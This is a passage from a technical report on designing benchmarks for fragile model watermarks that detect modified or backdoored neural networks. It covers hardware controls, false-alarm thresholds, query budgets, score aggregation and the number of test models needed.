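The toolbox experiments also tested attacks in sequence. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, both forms of retraining, removed all eleven robust marks on both datasets, although no single attack removed all eleven on ImageNet. Sequences matter less for fragile marks, because a second modification usually gives the owner another chance to detect a change, unless the host uses it to restore the answers that the owner recorded. That case belongs in a separate test of hosts who know the method, together with hosts who recognise the owner's queries and answer them from the original model.

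### Intact models on other machines

The controls should include the unmodified model run on at least one other type of graphics card, with another software library, and with several batch sizes. For image classifiers, they should also include test inputs saved as ordinary image files, which rounds the pixel values.

Permuted copies would be an easy control to add. Swapping neurons doesn't change the function, but it changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so changes the rounding errors. If a black-box check reports a permuted copy as modified, it has almost certainly responded to those errors. A hash would also report the copy as modified, but correctly, because the weights are in different places.

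Once the controls show how often intact models fail, testers can set each method's alarm threshold to meet the same false alarm limit and give each method the same number of queries. This can reverse a ranking based on flip rates. Suppose a modification flips 50% of method A's test inputs and 30% of method B's, while moving the intact model to new hardware flips 2% of A's and 0.1% of B's. Each method gets ten queries, flips are independent, and the false alarm limit is 1%.

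| Method | Flips needed for an alarm | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1% | 94.5% |
| B | 1 | 1.0% | 97.2% |

Method A requires three flips to flag a model as modified because requiring only two would cause false alarms 1.6% of the time. Method B detects more modified models despite its much lower flip rate. Yin, Bai and others compared only flip rates, which cannot reveal such a difference.

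False alarm limits of 1% for a single audit and 0.01% for hourly monitoring would cover most uses. Budgets of 1, 10 and 100 queries would suit both expensive and cheap APIs. For language models, the budget has to count replies, not prompts.

Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 checks in a row without an alarm. Checks repeated on one machine mostly measure that machine's rate, so the report should also give the worst result for any single combination of hardware and software.

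### Baselines, access and choice of models

The baseline of ordinary inputs should get the same budget as the test inputs. For classifiers, fixing a makes this baseline easy to calculate. If a modification changes 1% of ordinary answers, 100 random ordinary pictures detect it 63% of the time, so a method that needs 100 specially made inputs to reach 60% would not justify the effort of making them. This calculation assumes that one flip is enough to raise an alarm. If the controls show that a higher threshold is necessary, the baseline should use a higher threshold too.

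A common test should use the same modified models at every level of access: labels, ranked labels, probabilities, logprobs and sampled text. It should compare methods only within a level, and also show how much each method improves when the API returns more information.

The computing resources used for different tasks also need to be reported separately. According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, some papers use "efficiency" for the resources a network uses to answer queries, and others for the resources needed to make the watermark. MPAI separately measures the resources needed to make a mark and to check it, each with a 95% confidence interval, and suggests two standard machines. A fragile-watermark test could adopt this part almost unchanged and add the price of the queries.

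A common test should include ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 alongside newer networks. That setup is old and small, but without it new results couldn't be compared with most earlier ones. Lukas and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 didn't predict robustness on ImageNet, or the reverse, so they recommend testing on a small dataset, one with large images and one with many classes. The number of classes matters even more for fragile marks, since ties between many classes are hard to find.

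The models required by MPAI's 2026 document are VGG16, ResNet8 and three networks that produce or label pictures, with no transformer or language model among them. A fragile-watermark test should add a vision transformer and several open-weight language models, and replace them as hosts adopt new designs. Each edition of the test could keep one model from the previous one so that results remain comparable.

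### Whether to combine the families into one score

An average over families of modifications would be misleading, although a single number would make methods easy to rank. Suppose one method detects 99% of modified models in five families and 5% in the sixth, and another detects 80% in all six. The first has the higher average, 83.3% to 80%. But a host who knows the method and can choose between the modifications will choose the sixth family, where the first method detects only 5% of modified models.

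An average also depends on which families the organisers include. Splitting pruning into two kinds, as TinyChange does, doubles pruning's weight without making it any more common or harmful. Weights based on how often hosts make each change would be better, but nobody has the data to set them.

The worst result in any family is a better summary for an owner who distrusts the host. Lukas and colleagues use similar reasoning for robust marks. They report the outcome when the attacker chooses the most damaging settings and the defender chooses the settings that limit this damage. But the worst result is the noisiest figure in the table when each family contains few models, and a single family that no method can detect would give all methods the same score.

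The main result should therefore list the smallest change detected in each family. If a journal or a buyer requires a single number, it should be the worst of these, with the family named. With separate results, the organisers also don't have to decide whether quantization is tampering. The maker of a semi-fragile watermark can declare in advance which families count as benign, and readers can look up the alarm rate for those and the miss rate for the others.

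### How many modified models

Running many checks on a few models can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose one in five backdoored models goes undetected whichever test inputs the owner sends. An experimenter who makes five backdoored models has a 33% chance of getting only detectable ones. In that case, running 10,000 checks on each would produce 50,000 detections and no misses, although the true miss rate is 20%. The extra checks measure how the result varies with the test inputs, but the experiment still contains only five backdoored models.

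The modified model is therefore the unit of evidence. If the true miss rate is q, the chance that a check catches all n separately modified models is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Modified models, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
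| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A check that detects all five models in a test could therefore still miss almost half of all such models. Showing a miss rate under 5% takes 59 models with no misses, or 93 with one miss. IBSF with five inputs detected all ten models of each kind, so its miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as 26%. MPAI's procedure correctly counts networks but lets the tester choose how many to use.

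The same rule should apply to uncertainty in other measures. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole models and variants as well as individual tests. These intervals are wide, but they reflect the uncertainty more accurately than intervals based on thousands of repeated queries.

The models also have to differ meaningfully from one another. Fine-tuned models can start from the same original if they use different data samples, random seeds and, for backdoors, triggers. Quantization and magnitude pruning are deterministic, so the experimenter needs 59 separately trained originals. The results then apply to similarly trained networks, and a different architecture needs its own sample.

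This is affordable for image classifiers. In the toolbox experiments, training a model took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet on a graphics card that cost $0.43 an hour to rent. At those rates, 59 originals would cost about $25 for CIFAR-10 and $2,500 for ImageNet. One fine-tuning run can supply a saved copy for every level of change, which limits the added cost. A researcher on a small budget could make 59 models at the level where the method is supposed to reach its limit and ten at each of the other levels.

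Training 59 large language models for such a test is impractical. Researchers can use openly published models instead, but many belong to a few families and share training data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Chauvin and colleagues used nine in their 2026 experiments. Even if those nine were independent, a check that caught the 4-bit copy of every one could still have a miss rate of 28%.
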